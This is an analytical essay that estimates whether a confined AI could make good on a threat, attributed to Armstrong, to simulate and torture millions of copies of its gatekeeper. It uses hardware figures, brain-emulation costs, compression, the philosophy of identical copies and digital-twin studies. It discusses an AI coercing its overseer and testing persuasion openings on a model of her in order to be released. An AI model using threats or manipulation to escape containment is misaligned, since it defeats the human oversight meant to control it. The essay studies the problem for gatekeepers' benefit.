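The meter reading can lower the cap on runs. Thirty days at full power use about 7,300 kilowatt-hours. If the meter showed 2,000, the processors could have completed about 19,000 five-minute runs at full-power efficiency, instead of 69,000. She should allow for somewhat more runs, because operators can lower the H100's 700-watt power limit and chips often do more operations per joule below full power.

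Actual simulations fall far short of these peak figures. On the chips that Schöfmann and colleagues measured, simulating a whole brain in real time would take about 4 megawatts, roughly 400 times what the server draws. With 10.2 kilowatts of the same hardware, a five-minute conversation would take about 34 hours, so 30 days would be enough for 21. The gatekeeper can't use 21 as a cap, because a better program or chip could exceed it, but it roughly indicates what someone could do today with a map of her synapses and enough memory to store it.

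### One of the largest data centres

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has more computing capacity than any other AI data centre known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100 chips in August 2026, with 946 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. Epoch AI counts an H100-equivalent as 1,979 teraFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity. The rate halves in 16-bit arithmetic, so the whole site comes to about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the same as 139,000 of the eight-GPU servers.

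At the standard estimate, these processors could run 1.1 million copies in real time. They could run three million copies of the five-minute conversation in under 15 minutes, and 9.5 billion in 30 days. As far as arithmetic goes, the hunch of Armstrong's first readers that no machine could simulate a person millions of times is wrong for this hardware.

Memory again gives a lower number. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said 550,000 GPUs were working at Colossus 2 as of 25 September 2026. Epoch AI thinks they are NVIDIA's B200 and B300 chips. If each had the B200's 180 gigabytes of memory, together they would hold about 99 petabytes, enough for 990 copies of 100 terabytes each. B300s have more memory, so the total is probably somewhat higher.

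Those 990 copies would each have to run about 1,100 times faster than real time to use all the site's processing capacity. Schöfmann and colleagues reached only 22.7 times real time with a far smaller model, and whole-brain models have run slower than real time. Running in real time, the 990 copies could complete about 8.6 million five-minute runs in 30 days instead of 9.5 billion.

That would still be several million copies, as many as Armstrong's AI threatened to torture. The thousand-year punishments remain infeasible, because a million of them would take about 900 years, counting only processing time. But an hour of torture for each of a million copies would take 55 minutes, so the machine could carry out that smaller threat in full if it had enough memory.

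A confined AI probably wouldn't have all of Colossus 2 to itself. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI division, Anthropic and Cursor as users of the site, and notes that a data centre can run many separate jobs at once. The gatekeeper may count only the AI's share if she is sure that the AI can't reach the rest.

Published figures for the site's capacity also differ a little. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, puts it at more than 1.2 gigawatts and adds that it is unclear how much of the company's installed hardware in the area is running. Using 1.2 gigawatts instead of 946 megawatts would raise a power-based cap by about 27%.

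The sites with the most power don't always have the most computing capacity. In November 2026, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most power for computing, about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. But Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives it only 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 uses different chips, which perform about one and a half times as many operations per joule. A gatekeeper who measured Colossus 2's power and assumed New Carlisle's efficiency would set her cap a third too low.

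These caps go out of date quickly because the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1,824,000 H100-equivalents in early 2027, which would raise the real-time limit from 1.1 million copies to 1.8 million.

### How the cap changes with the cost of a copy

The worked examples combined the standard estimate for processing with the low estimate for memory. The table below uses the low, middle and high estimates per copy for processing and memory together, with 16-bit rates for both machines. A number below one means that the machine can't run or hold a whole copy.

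| Limit | Low cost (10^13 FLOP per subjective second, 0.1 petabytes) | Middle cost (10^15 FLOP, 1 petabyte) | High cost (10^21 FLOP, 8 petabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server: copies at once in real time, by processing rate | 800 | 8 | 0.000008 |
| Server: copies in GPU memory | 0.0064 | 0.00064 | 0.00008 |
| Server: five-minute runs in 30 days, by processing rate | 6.9 million | 69,000 | 0.07 |
| Colossus 2: copies at once in real time, by processing rate | 110 million | 1.1 million | 1.1 |
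| Colossus 2: copies in GPU memory | 990 | 99 | 12 |
| Colossus 2: five-minute runs in 30 days, by processing rate | 950 billion | 9.5 billion | 9,500 |
| Colossus 2: five-minute runs in 30 days, if copies also have to fit in GPU memory and run in real time | 8.6 million | 860,000 | 9,500 |

Colossus 2 is about 140,000 times faster than the server, but the high estimate of the processing power a copy needs is 100 million times the low one. A gatekeeper would therefore learn more from a good estimate of that requirement than from finding out whether the AI has one server or the largest AI data centre in the world.

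At the high estimate of the computing needed, the server would take 14 months to run a single five-minute conversation, so an AI that had been running for 30 days could not have finished one. But she can't assume that a run needs at least that much computing. At the low estimate, the same server's processing power would allow 6.9 million runs of that conversation in 30 days. It would also allow one thousand-year punishment in about 15 months, although a million of them would take over a million years.

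Accounting for memory narrows the spread, because the estimates of memory per copy differ by a factor of only 80. On Colossus 2, memory limits the number of copies at the low and middle estimates, and processing power limits it at the high estimate. On the server, GPU memory can't hold a whole copy at any of the three estimates.

### Physical limits on power are far too loose

One way to avoid depending on present chips is to base the bound on physics. The AI's hardware might be unfamiliar, but it can't break the laws of thermodynamics.

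Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith used to set an upper limit on the computation in a brain, also sets one for the server. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so a machine that draws 10 kilowatts can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^24 bits a second. Running the chips colder wouldn't raise this limit, because the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chips saved.

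Converting this to FLOP/s depends on how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's note argues for about ten in 8-bit arithmetic, because an operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, which loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. Ten kilowatts would then allow 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP/s, which is 44 million times the server's actual rate and enough to run 350 million copies in real time at the standard estimate. That many copies could complete a million thousand-year punishments in about three years. A gatekeeper who relied on Landauer's principle alone could not rule out any part of Armstrong's threat.

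The principle applies only to operations that erase information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in theory use less energy. Nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

Engineers might fairly soon make chips more efficient, though still short of Landauer's limit. Forethought's note cites an Epoch AI estimate that current chip technology could become about 200 times more efficient. Starting from 10^13 FLOP per joule, that would give a 10-kilowatt machine about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, enough for 20,000 real-time copies at the standard estimate.

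The human brain runs one person in real time on about 20 watts, so physics evidently permits that. An upper limit based on power alone therefore can't be lower than one copy per 20 watts. For 10 kilowatts, that is 500 copies at once, or 4.3 million five-minute conversations in 30 days. To argue for a lower limit, the gatekeeper would need to know something about the hardware besides its power draw.

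Limits from a machine's mass are weaker still. *Simulation Inferences*, an essay on what the inhabitants of a simulation could infer about the computer running it, cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that operates at the limits of fundamental physics. Such a computer could store about 10^31 bits, enough for more than 10^16 copies at 100 terabytes each. The essay uses such limits in reverse, to estimate how small the host computer could be. Assuming one mind needs 10^17 operations a second, it concludes only that the host must be somewhat larger than the Planck length cubed, a volume far smaller than a proton.

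### Which numbers are certain

For a server in a locked room, the gatekeeper can be nearly certain of the hardware figures in the division. The memory can't hold more than its capacity, and the processors can't run much faster than their peak rate. Real programs run well below that peak, as CerebroSim did, but this can only make her cap on the number of copies too high.

Unless she runs the data centre, she would be working from estimates. Epoch AI expects its figures for the computing capacity of the largest sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80% of the time, and its power figures within a factor of 1.4. It thinks its capacity estimate for Colossus 2 is more reliable than most because the company disclosed the types and numbers of its chips. The site's average power draw is probably below its maximum, since AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity. All these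 errors are far smaller than the uncertainty about how much computing power a copy needs.

The accuracy of the efficiency figure e depends on how well she knows the chips. If she can identify the model, she can calculate e from the specification. If the box is unopened, she has to guess the efficiency of the best hardware in existence and revise that guess with each new generation. The speed-up s is even less certain, because it is based on what simulations have achieved so far, and nobody has shown how fast a whole-brain simulation could run.

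The values of f and m are the least certain. The strongest result for the server, that it can't store even one copy, depends entirely on m, and published estimates of m vary enormously. Izhikevich needed 10,000 terabytes. *Simulation Inferences* quotes an estimate by Cherniak that the cerebral cortex can store about 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes, assuming that each synapse holds about one bit and each neuron has a thousand synapses available for memory. That is an estimate of what a person could have learned, and a running simulation would need space for much else. But if a program could run with 1.25 terabytes, the server's 37 terabytes could hold 29 copies instead of none.

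## Can compression or shared computation raise the number of copies?

The server's limit of zero copies depends on each copy taking up at least 100 terabytes. An AI could exceed that limit if it stored the synapses in less space or let many copies share the same stored data. It might also exceed the processing limit if one computation could serve several copies.

### Rebuilding synapses from a random seed

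The random numbers in a computer program usually come from a formula that returns the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. CerebroSim, the simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, uses this to avoid storing its synapses. When a neuron fires, the program computes a seed from the neuron's identity and a few other values. From the seed it generates the target, strength and signal delay of each of the neuron's connections. It discards these numbers after use and generates the same ones again the next time the neuron fires.

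Feng and colleagues measured the savings on 144 nodes, in a test covering 0.78% of the brain's regions. Removing index entries for neurons with no connections on a given processor cut memory use to 65.0% of the baseline. Regenerating the synapses as well cut it to 21.8%, with a negligible effect on running time. At the same ratio, 100 terabytes of synapses would shrink to about 22, less than the server's 37 terabytes of memory and disks.

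The method works because CerebroSim draws its synapses at random, so any set the seed produces will do. A copy of the gatekeeper, however, needs her particular set. A 64-bit seed can produce at most 2^64 brains, or about 1.8 × 10^19. If each of 10^14 synapses can have any of 26 strengths, as measurements in rats suggest, there are about 2^(4.7 × 10^14) possible brains. Almost none of them can be produced from a 64-bit seed, and there is no reason to expect that hers can.

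Regeneration also requires the synapses to stay fixed for the whole run, because a seed can reproduce only their original values. A copy that can recall the AI's opening words five minutes later has changed. The program would have to store the changes and reapply them each time it rebuilt a synapse. There might be few of them, so learning during the conversation is a smaller obstacle than what the gatekeeper learned beforehand.

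### A shared human model and a file for each person

A better method would separate what people have in common from what distinguishes them. The AI would store one model of a human brain and, for each person, a file of person-specific data that records how she departs from it. If the model takes S bytes and each file takes d bytes, N different people take up

S + N × d

bytes, instead of N × (S + d). When the files are small compared with the model, the saving is enormous.

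A counting argument sets a minimum for d. Suppose the AI must distinguish 2^k possible people, all equally likely given the shared model. There is one file of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, so there are 2^k − 1 files shorter than k bits, one too few to give each person a different file. Some people can have shorter files, but fewer than one in 500 can have a file of k − 10 bits or fewer.

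This applies to every method of compression. A seed, a formula or a neural network that generates the data has to single out one person among the 2^k, so the AI needs about k bits to specify the seed, formula or network. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, a study of how much networks of neurons can store, uses the same result to bound what a synapse can hold. A synapse with n possible strengths can store at most log2 n bits in its strength. If it could also have grown in any of several places, its location can store more.

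Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, count possibilities in this way for vocabulary. Suppose a child is born with 40,000 concepts and must learn which of 40,000 words goes with each. There are 40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 × ... × 1 ways to pair them, so picking out the right one takes about 554,000 bits, or 69 kilobytes. Every English speaker has learned nearly the same pairing, though, so the AI could put it in the shared model and leave it out of the files. How small d can get therefore depends on how much of a person the shared model predicts, and nobody has built such a model.

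The argument limits only exact storage. A copy that differs from the gatekeeper by less than the brain's own noise might still be faithful, so the AI would only have to record differences big enough to matter.

### How much a person has learned

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember*, estimated how much a person holds in long-term memory from performance on memory tests, without counting synapses. Merkle (1988) describes the main method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory*. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, sentences and short passages of music. Minutes or days later, the experimenters tested them with true/false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to measure how much could be guessed. Landauer converted the difference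 in scores into bits and divided by the time people had spent on the material.

Landauer's estimate was close to two bits per second for every kind of material, or somewhat more than 10^9 bits (a few hundred megabytes) over a lifetime. Merkle thinks it is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. According to Mollica and Piantadosi, Landauer's other techniques gave the same order of magnitude. In one of them, he assumed that the brain stores each picture as a random code. Short codes would often match by chance and make people "recognise" pictures they had never seen, so the number of mistakes indicates how long the codes are. Such estimates range from 10 to 14 bits per picture. Landauer has published a reply to a detailed critique of his work.

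Synapses give much higher figures. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. Some nerve fibres made two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain adjusts a synapse. In 17 such pairs, the sizes typically varied by only about 8%. Across all synapses, the largest were 60 times the size of the smallest. That range has room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, and since a synapse's size closely tracks its strength, each synapse can store about 4.7 bits.

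Later measurements are mostly lower. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) used a different method and found 24 distinguishable synapse sizes and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports 4.1 bits in the same part of the hippocampus but only 2 bits in the neighbouring dentate gyrus, where synapses came in five distinguishable sizes. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports between 1.9 and 3.4 bits across mammals.

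Multiplying bits per synapse by the number of synapses gives a total capacity, which may differ from the amount of information the synapses jointly record about an experience. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2024) reports that, in simulated groups of up to 16 synapses, information about a learned pattern grew slightly faster than the number of synapses, roughly as that number to the power of 1.1.

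| What the estimate counts | Bits | Storage | People whose data would fit in the server's 640 GB of GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an adult has learned about English (best guess) | 1.25 × 10^7 | 1.6 MB | 410,000 |
| Lifetime memory, from memory tests | 10^9 | 125 MB | about 5,000 |
| One bit for each of 1,000 synapses on 10^10 cortical neurons | 10^13 | 1.25 TB | 0.5 |
| Two bits for each of 10^14 synapses | 2 × 10^14 | 25 TB | 0.03 |
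| 4.7 bits for each of 10^14 synapses | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59 TB | 0.01 |

The highest estimate is almost half a million times Landauer's. Part of the gap arises because a synapse count measures capacity, while a memory test measures what people can show they remember. Merkle points out that the brain is highly redundant, so many synapses may contribute little to memory. Landauer suspected that the brain has far more hardware than its memories require, and that the surplus lets people retrieve facts flexibly. If so, an AI might store the gatekeeper's memories in 125 megabytes but still have to unpack them into a vast network before the copy could think as she does.

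The figure of 5,000 people also leaves out a good deal. Landauer's tests did not cover skills such as riding a bicycle, or working memory, which holds what a person has in mind at the moment. They reveal little about temperament or what fear feels like. On the other hand, Landauer's total includes knowledge that a shared model could supply, such as English. The person-specific part might therefore be larger or smaller than 10^9 bits. Each file stores only the difference between one person and the shared model, so the machine must also hold the model and the data that changes as each copy runs.

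### Copies of one woman can share her file

Armstrong's AI doesn't need 5,000 different people. It needs many copies of one gatekeeper, who all have the same past. One file therefore serves all of them, and so does one set of synapses, even without any compression. Only the running state has to exist separately for each copy. If that takes w bytes, the number of copies in memory is at most

(M − S − d) / w,

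where M is the machine's memory. The earlier limit, M / m, charged every copy for a full set of synapses.

In the simplest model neurons, the running state is one voltage per neuron. At four bytes each, 86 billion voltages take 344 gigabytes, about 1/290 of the 100 terabytes for synapses. The five-segment neurons have a voltage and three numbers for the channels in each segment, or 20 numbers per neuron, which take about 7 terabytes per copy. If every synapse also has its own changing value, such as how far recent use has weakened it, each copy takes another 100 terabytes and sharing saves little.

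With the simplest neurons, Colossus 2 could store her synapses once, in 100 of its 99,000 terabytes, and have room for the voltages of about 290,000 copies, compared with the earlier figure of 990. Running in real time, 290,000 copies could complete 2.5 billion five-minute runs in 30 days. However, they would still have to read the shared synapses whenever a signal arrived. If the site's 550,000 chips read their memory only as fast as an H100, they could run about 180,000 copies in real time when neurons fire once every ten seconds, and 18,000 when they fire once a second, which is still 18 times the earlier limit.

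The server's limit of zero copies is harder to raise, because the machine can't hold even one uncompressed set of synapses. The AI would need a shared model small enough to fit in memory beside a copy's running state, and a way to turn the person's file into synapses as the simulation needed them. With both, the eight GPUs could hold one copy's voltages and, at the standard estimate, run that copy at eight times real time. Memory would then no longer keep the AI below the 69,000 runs a month that the processors allow.

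Nobody knows how to generate a working human brain from so little stored data, let alone one that works like a particular person's. The gatekeeper's cap of zero copies therefore holds only while an AI can't compress a brain that far, and a strong AI may be better at compression than the people who designed its box. The counting argument shows only that the AI needs enough storage for the information content of what it has to store, which could be millions of times less than 100 terabytes.

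### Skipping and caching

The processing limit assumes that the AI computes every signal in every copy. *Simulation Inferences* describes several ways a simulator might avoid such work. One is lazy evaluation, in which the program computes a detail only when something depends on it, so it doesn't have to simulate the far side of a wall that no one is looking at. This could eliminate almost all the computation needed to simulate a universe. It doesn't help the AI exceed the limit, because the FLOP count per copy already includes only the gatekeeper's brain, not the room, the terminal or the rest of the world.

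The AI might instead simulate only part of the brain. In CerebroSim's model, the cortex has about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and the cerebellum, brainstem and other deep structures have the rest. Simulating only the cortex would cut the number of neurons by a factor of about five. That reduction is small compared with the uncertainty in the computing resources each copy needs, and a brain without a brainstem would be a doubtful candidate for a faithful copy.

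Caching can save far more without changing the result. A program that caches stores the answer to a calculation and looks it up when the same calculation comes up again. QEMU, which lets one kind of processor run programs written for another, translates instructions in chunks and keeps each translation, so it does almost no translation work when a chunk recurs. A program can also save computation by sacrificing accuracy. An early, somewhat inaccurate emulator of the Nintendo NES console ran on a 25 MHz processor, while a much more accurate one needs 1,600 MHz.

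The Game of Life shows how much computation caching can save. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Influence therefore spreads at most one cell per step, so a square of 16 by 16 cells determines the state of its central 8 by 8 cells four steps later. Hashlife, an algorithm by Bill Gosper, stores each such result and reuses it whenever the same square appears again, anywhere in the grid. It does the same with larger squares, which it can advance by more steps at once. On highly repetitive patterns, the work can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem size, or even more slowly.

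These savings depend on repetition, and a single brain seems to contain little of it. In the Game of Life, every cell obeys the same rule, so a result from one part of the grid is valid everywhere else. Two groups of neurons have different connections, so they would behave differently even if they started in the same state. A group could therefore reuse only its own past results. If we round each neuron's voltage to one of 100 levels, a group of 100 neurons has 10^200 possible combinations, while a five-minute conversation in steps of 0.1 milliseconds has only three million steps. Real voltages cluster near their resting values, so far fewer combinations occur in practice, but the number would have to be about 10^190 times smaller for exact repeats to become common.

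Smaller units repeat more often, but a simple neuron takes so few operations to update that fetching a stored answer from memory would save little work. The most common repeated event is a neuron staying silent, which the low estimate of the computing power needed per copy already excludes.

Copies of one woman, however, repeat much of the same computation. They have the same connections, and if they start in the same state, they go through the same states until something makes them differ. The AI could run the first 290 seconds of a five-minute conversation once, save the result, and start many separate runs of the last ten seconds from there. At the standard estimate, the server's processors could complete about two million of these short runs in 30 days, compared with 69,000 full conversations. As with any shortened run, the total subjective time would hardly change, and there would be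 only one copy during the first 290 seconds.

### Runs that are exactly alike

If the copies never differ, even the last ten seconds need computing only once, because two runs of the same deterministic program with the same starting state and inputs do the same thing at every step. Commenters in *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life*, a forum thread about running two identical simulations of a person, note that on real machines random numbers, lost network packets and memory errors can each make one run drift from the other. Another commenter replies that engineers already solve these problems, for instance in multiplayer games that keep the same simulation synchronised on distant computers.

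An AI could run the gatekeeper once and claim that the run stands for a million identical copies. Whether that claim could be true depends on how one counts experiences. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. He calls the two-experience view Duplication and the one-experience view Unification.

Bostrom argues for Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state happened to exist elsewhere. The universe may also be infinite, and then every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain at all, because the experience would exist anyway. Bostrom finds this unacceptable. In a 2008 mailing-list discussion,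 Bruno called rejecting Unification for that reason "wishful thinking" and said that ethics survives because some histories are rarer than others, even if every experience occurs.

His other argument concerns evidence. In an infinite universe some observers, through error or deception, measure the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 K when it is really 2.7 K. We can trust our reading of 2.7 K because far more observers get that reading than the wrong one. Under Unification each possible experience exists just once, however many brains have it, so we could not use the number of observers as evidence. The gatekeeper's N/(N + 1) relies on the same kind of counting, so someone who rejects Duplication has less reason to be swayed by a large N.

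The only published defence of Unification that Bostrom could find was by Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps them piece by piece until each brain's matter has moved to the other end. Zuboff argued that you never move across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that each end has one stream of experience throughout, and that Zuboff's story is no reason to count the two streams as one.

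### What the counting views do to the cap

Under Duplication, identical copies count separately, but only if the AI spends computing power on each of them. To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagines splitting every copper wire in a computer lengthwise. Putting an insulator down the middle of each wire creates two computers, because each half would now respond separately if its inputs were different. Drawing an imaginary line there changes nothing, and moving the insulated halves apart doesn't create any more computers. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, likewise hold that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience, provided the two implementations are independent.

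By this standard, a program that computes the gatekeeper's next state once and writes it to a million places in memory is running one copy. The records don't compute anything, and altering one of them would not start a separate train of thought. So N = 1, and the gatekeeper's credence that she is a copy can be at most 50%. The AI would have to do the computation 69,000 times to get N = 69,000 and raise that maximum to 99.999%. Under Duplication, the limit (F × T) / (f × t) therefore applies to identical copies too.

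Bostrom also argues that a computer with unreliable parts might produce a fractional quantity of experience, such as 0.85 of a stream. A run on faulty hardware would then count as less than one copy, so using unreliable parts would not give the AI more copies than it has independent runs.

The standard is harder to apply to a program that runs the gatekeeper once and keeps a list of a million entries, each with an instruction to start a separate run if that entry ever receives a different input. Each entry would respond separately to a change, as Bostrom's insulated wires do. But an error in the shared computation would affect all million entries at once, unlike an error in one of a million separate computers. If the entries counted as people, the AI could add another million with almost no extra hardware, so limiting its hardware would not limit N. It is hard to believe that a longer list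 contains more people, and a gatekeeper who relies on a cap has to reject the idea that it does.

Under Unification, identical runs add no experiences, so the AI has no reason to repeat a computation. Giving each copy a slightly different conversation wouldn't help it either. The gatekeeper knows what she has just heard and felt, so she could only be a copy with exactly the same experience, and Unification merges all such copies with the original. If she counts experiences, there is only one, produced by both her brain and the machine, and N/(N + 1) doesn't apply. If she counts people instead, the formula is unaffected. Bostrom says explicitly that the number of experiences doesn't settle the number of persons, and Elga's rule is about predicaments, each with a marked person in it. She would therefore need more than Unification to lower her credence that she is a copy.

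In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai asks how much identical copies are worth, which is a separate question from how many there are. In his thought experiment, the owners of 100 identical simulations of our world have almost run out of money. They can shut down 99 and keep the last one running until the universe ends, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Both options leave one simulation on average. Wei Dai prefers to keep one for certain, because extra identical copies seem to him to add little as long as one survives. He points out that this conflicts with utilitarianism, which appears to give every copy its full value, and says he has no good idea how to solve the problem.

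One commenter proposed testing that intuition by supposing that someone else is running another 50 copies of our world whose survival is assured. Indifference between the two options then seems more reasonable, which suggests that the preference came from wanting to avoid extinction, not from discounting copies. Another commenter saw no difference between 50 copies and one, but a great difference between one and none.

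If Wei Dai's intuition is right, a threat to torture a million identical copies may be hardly worse than a threat to torture one. That would weaken the AI's threat against a gatekeeper who cares about her copies. It wouldn't reassure a gatekeeper who fears being a copy herself, because valuing identical copies less doesn't change how many there are.

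## Would a much cheaper, coarser model of the gatekeeper be enough?

The caps so far apply only if the AI has to simulate a brain. A language model that has read some of the gatekeeper's messages can write replies in her style with a tiny fraction of that computation, so the AI could run far more of these models than the caps allow. Whether this matters depends on what the AI would use them for.

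### What the AI could use a model for

The AI might want to predict whether the gatekeeper will release it. If it can guess her answers, it can try hundreds of openings on a model of her and keep the one that works. The method that takes the least computing power is to write her side of the conversation in its working notes, without running a separate program. Predicting the outcome of a single conversation may take even less, since an AI that always predicts refusal will usually be right if nearly all gatekeepers refuse.

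The AI might want a being that suffers, which is all the opening of Armstrong's threat requires. The victim doesn't have to resemble the gatekeeper or even be human. Zanichelli and colleagues say one graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system, and they estimate that a mouse simulation needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, the 140,000 neurons of a fruit fly take 2 to 4 gigabytes, and the eight-GPU server could hold 150 to 300 fly brains in GPU memory. A whole mouse brain takes about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes, so the server can't fit even one in GPU memory, although it has the processing power for 80. Nobody knows whether a simulated fly or mouse would feel anything, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't address consciousness in their report. But a gatekeeper can't use figures for human brains to cap the number of beings the AI might hurt.

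Or the AI might want a being whose experience matches the gatekeeper's. The claim "you may be a copy" requires such a being, because Elga's rule covers only predicaments that feel exactly alike from the inside. If the machine is running a fly in agony, or a program that outputs the word "refuse", the gatekeeper can't be either of them, since she sees a room and remembers her drive to work. She may pity the fly or worry about being predictable, but she has no new reason to doubt where she is. Simulating her brain in some biological detail is the only way of producing a matching experience for which anyone has estimated the computing power, and it takes at least 10^13 FLOP per subjective second on the low estimate.

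### A language model trained on a diary

Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing "simulation" from "emulation", which many people use interchangeably. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation, as in their hardware estimates, must also reproduce the internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

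One example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but it is likely to fail in situations unlike those in the diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible one. An emulation would retrieve the memory if the writer's brain had stored it, and otherwise report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues, who give this example, call the diary an information bottleneck because it contains far less information than it would take to specify the writer's brain, so a great many different brains could have written the same pages.

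An AI trying only to predict the gatekeeper can use a simulation, because it only needs to get her outputs right. But a program could produce all her words while having no experience, or one quite unlike hers. An emulation is a better candidate for having an experience like hers if experience depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, which is a common view. However, Zanichelli and colleagues, who set minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, warn that a model can meet them without being accurate.

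### How well language models imitate particular people

Researchers call a language model that answers as a specific person a "digital twin". Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which was originally released as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. A language model then read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The participants also took the survey themselves, then repeated it two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice.

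*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the headline result from 2024, models matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that such a percentage is the model's accuracy divided by the participant's accuracy in repeating her own answers, so 100% means that the model matches her answers as accurately as she repeats them two weeks later.

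Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, using Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The revision reports the accuracies before division:

| Source of the answers | Answers that match the participant's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, told only demographic details | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the interview | 69.4% |
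| Claude Opus 5.5, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, given the same material and trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best version of Claude Opus 5.5 scores 72.8%, which is 92% of the participants' own consistency of 79.5%. Someone who always gives the most common answer, without knowing anything about anybody, reaches 75% of that consistency. In raw scores, that strategy is about 20 percentage points below the participants' consistency, and the model closes two thirds of that gap.

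The participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The interviews didn't help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with the most information was off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for guessing the sample's average choice. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Releasing an AI has consequences, so it is probably more like these games than an opinion survey.

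Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset for the same purpose. Their 2,058 participants answered 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The models then predicted the participants' answers to classic experiments, which the researchers had held back. The models were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% for people repeating the same tasks, a ratio of 88%.

The results of a harder test were much less favorable. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from that dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and compared each person's answers with her twin's. They measured accuracy by how far apart the two answers were, so a 5 and a 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. Across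 people, the correlation between the twins' and humans' answers was only 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation from one person to the next.

Better models and richer data have improved on this, though unevenly. Park and colleagues checked for the same weakness by comparing each imitation with both the real person and a generic imitation. Given only demographic details, the model agreed with the generic imitation 75% of the time and with the person 61%. Given interviews and surveys, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic imitation 64%. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins could reproduce the average result of an experiment while giving little information about which individuals departed from it. Shuffling the simulated answers among the participants would leave the average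 unchanged. Newer models and more detailed personal information helped on some of their measures, but not reliably.

Survey answers are very different from conversation, which some researchers have tested directly. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an early experiment in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett answered ten questions and GPT-3, then a leading language model, answered each of them four times in his manner. Readers tried to pick out Dennett's own answers, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. Twenty-five experts on his work were right 51% of the time, and people with no background in philosophy did little better than chance.

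*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used far more personal material, about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. The volunteer answered 60 questions, and so did five kinds of imitation, all built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Seven friends ranked the replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's, and they put the genuine reply first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had seen only a short profile, did not, and they ranked one imitation significantly above the real person.

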